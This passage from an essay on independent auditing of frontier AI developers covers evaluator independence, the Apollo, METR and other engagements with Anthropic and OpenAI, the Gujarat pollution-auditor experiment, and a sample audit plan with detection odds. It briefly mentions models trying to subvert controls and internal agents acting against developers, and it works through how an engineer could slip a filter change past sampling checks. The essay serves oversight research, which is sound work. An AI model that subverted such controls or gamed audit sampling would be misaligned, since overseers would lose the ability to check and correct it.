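- Evaluators must be independent. The developer can't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
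- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the board. Developers may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
- Developers must not retaliate against unwelcome findings, and evaluators' funding should survive them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

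Charnock and colleagues add that the work should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent problems. They would start with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner on September 18. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so whether it meets the forum's first condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic selects the evaluators, grants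 their access, and could presumably end that access.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce is the third evaluator. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the internals of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which is closer to technical help than to an audit.

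Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12. The published terms support this criticism. METR's alignment assessment covers one training run, so a clean result would be weak evidence about the others. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and such conversations provide the kind of evidence that logs are least able to replace. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, which partly offsets the restriction. OpenAI may also ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

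These engagements had only recently begun, but METR had completed others earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk of AI agents used inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. The inspection was unusually deep, but it covered four weeks, so it was a sampled inspection rather than continuous oversight.

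METR's test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, which found the coverage gaps described earlier, produced a 26-page report for the company. At first, only some METR staff received a redacted copy, and more detailed public findings followed in May (METR, 2026). Delaying publication gives a developer time to fix a weakness before outsiders learn how to exploit it. The contract should set the length of the delay in advance, or the developer could use repairs as a reason to postpone publication indefinitely.

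Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may come to see problems as the staff do. The developer could keep the same auditing organisation but rotate the evaluators each year, so that newcomers question what their predecessors had come to accept. Their colleagues outside the office can review the evidence without knowing the people involved.

### Who checks the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many of them to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

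For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat a random selection of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

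Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Checking a smokestack is also simpler than auditing an AI developer, since a second technician can take the same reading with the same instrument. The method would work best for safety tests that auditors can rerun, and less well for judgements about whether a company's safety culture is sound, on which two honest auditors might differ.

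AI auditing mostly follows the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Under the Illinois law, each developer hires its own auditor. The law bars fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. Brundage and colleagues call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Other industries have capped the share of an auditor's fees that may come from one client at 10% or 15%. Such a cap is hard to meet with so few frontier developers, since a specialist firm with six equal clients would get 17% of its fees from each.

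Some auditors refuse payment from AI developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage leads, took no compensation for its work with Google DeepMind and accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives. Such auditors still depend on developers for access, because a developer can decline to invite a critical auditor back. Donations may also be too small to fund multi-year audits that cost several million dollars a year.

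A public body could apply the Gujarat design by keeping a pool of accredited auditors, assigning one at random to each developer, and paying the auditors from a levy on all developers. A second team would then repeat some of the work. Suppose an auditor reruns the safety check on 60 changes and falsely reports five as clean. A second team that repeats six of the 60 checks, chosen at random, has a 42% chance of including at least one of those five, and a 69% chance if it repeats 12. As with the developer's own records, the selection must stay secret until the first auditor has submitted its results.

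Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors, because some will have conflicts of interest with a particular developer. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. This body would need to keep its inspection plans from leaking to the auditors it inspects, as the PCAOB's plans leaked to KPMG.

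### A plan for 1,000 changes a quarter

A fictional developer makes 1,000 changes a quarter to its assistant, four times as many as in the earlier examples. It claims that every change passed the safety check before going live. The auditor classes 20 as high-risk, because they involve new models, new tools or looser filters, and the other 980 as routine.

The release software logs every change with its version, the time and the result of every test run, including failures. A separate gateway logs each use of the assistant with the configuration that produced the answer. The developer also logs approvals, filter overrides and the jobs on its chips. Every minute it sends a summary hash to the auditor and to a second outside witness.

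The cloud provider sends the auditor the list of machines that run the assistant, because the developer could leave a machine off its own list. Two hundred times a quarter, software picks a machine and a moment at random, takes an attested hash of the live settings and looks for the matching entry in the log. The cloud provider also sends its bills directly to the auditor for the compute accounts.

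On each working day, the auditor makes an unannounced visit with a probability of 1 in 30, which gives about two visits a quarter. Certain events trigger an extra visit within two days:

- The log shows a change without a passing result, and the developer can't explain it within a day.
- The live settings on a machine don't match any logged change.
- The recorder falls silent for more than ten minutes.
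- The assistant's refusal rate drops sharply without a logged cause.
- Someone reports serious harm, or a whistleblower contacts the auditor.

The table gives each part's chance of catching a particular violation within one quarter. It assumes that the auditor recognises 80% of the false passes it examines, and that the other checks detect every violation they encounter.

| Part of the plan | Violation | Chance of detection | Remaining blind spot |
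|---|---|---|---|
| A program reads all 1,000 log entries | A logged change with no earlier pass | Close to 100% | Unlogged changes and false passes |
| The auditor reruns the check on all 20 high-risk changes | One false pass | 80% | Dangers that the check doesn't cover |
| The auditor reruns the check on 60 random routine changes | At least one of ten false passes | 40% | A single false pass, with a 5% chance |
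| 200 random comparisons of live settings | An unlogged setting on every machine for one day | 89% | The same setting for one hour, with a 9% chance |
| 300 questions from ordinary customer accounts | Dangerous answers to 1% of similar questions | 95% | Dangerous answers to one question in 10,000, with a 3% chance |
| Random visits | Managers who approve releases unread for ten working days | 29% | Staff who take more care while the auditor is there |
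| Compute accounts | A large undeclared training run | No reliable estimate | Small retraining jobs |

The 40% figure for routine changes is the weakest support for the central claim. If ten false passes occur every quarter, the chance of finding at least one rises to 87% over a year, provided the auditor doesn't keep making the same mistake. Doubling the sample would help sooner. If the safety check has 500 questions, the 80 reruns already require 40,000 answers a quarter. A computer can produce these easily, so the sample size is more likely to be limited by the time people have to investigate differences.

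The auditor shouldn't combine the percentages as if the checks were independent, because someone who wants to avoid one will probably try to avoid the others. An engineer who knew the plan could weaken the filter for an hour on a tenth of the machines and leave no log entry. The 200 comparisons would have about a 1% chance of catching this. Taking 20,000 comparisons, or one every six or seven minutes, would raise the chance to 60%. A better safeguard would be to have the machines reject unlogged settings, as described earlier, and to test that rule on each visit.

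More frequent comparisons can't reveal that the safety check uses the wrong questions. The plan therefore includes one announced week a year in which outside specialists write new questions, interview managers and reconsider which changes count as high-risk. Two embedded evaluators could do some of this all year and follow up alerts between visits. Every finding specifies the configuration it applies to and expires after 90 days, or sooner if something it depends on changes. Even with tamper-evident logs and unannounced visits, the audit would provide roughly AAL-2 assurance about the assistant. It would provide much less assurance about the developer as a whole, because the plan examines the developer's unreleased models only through the compute accounts.
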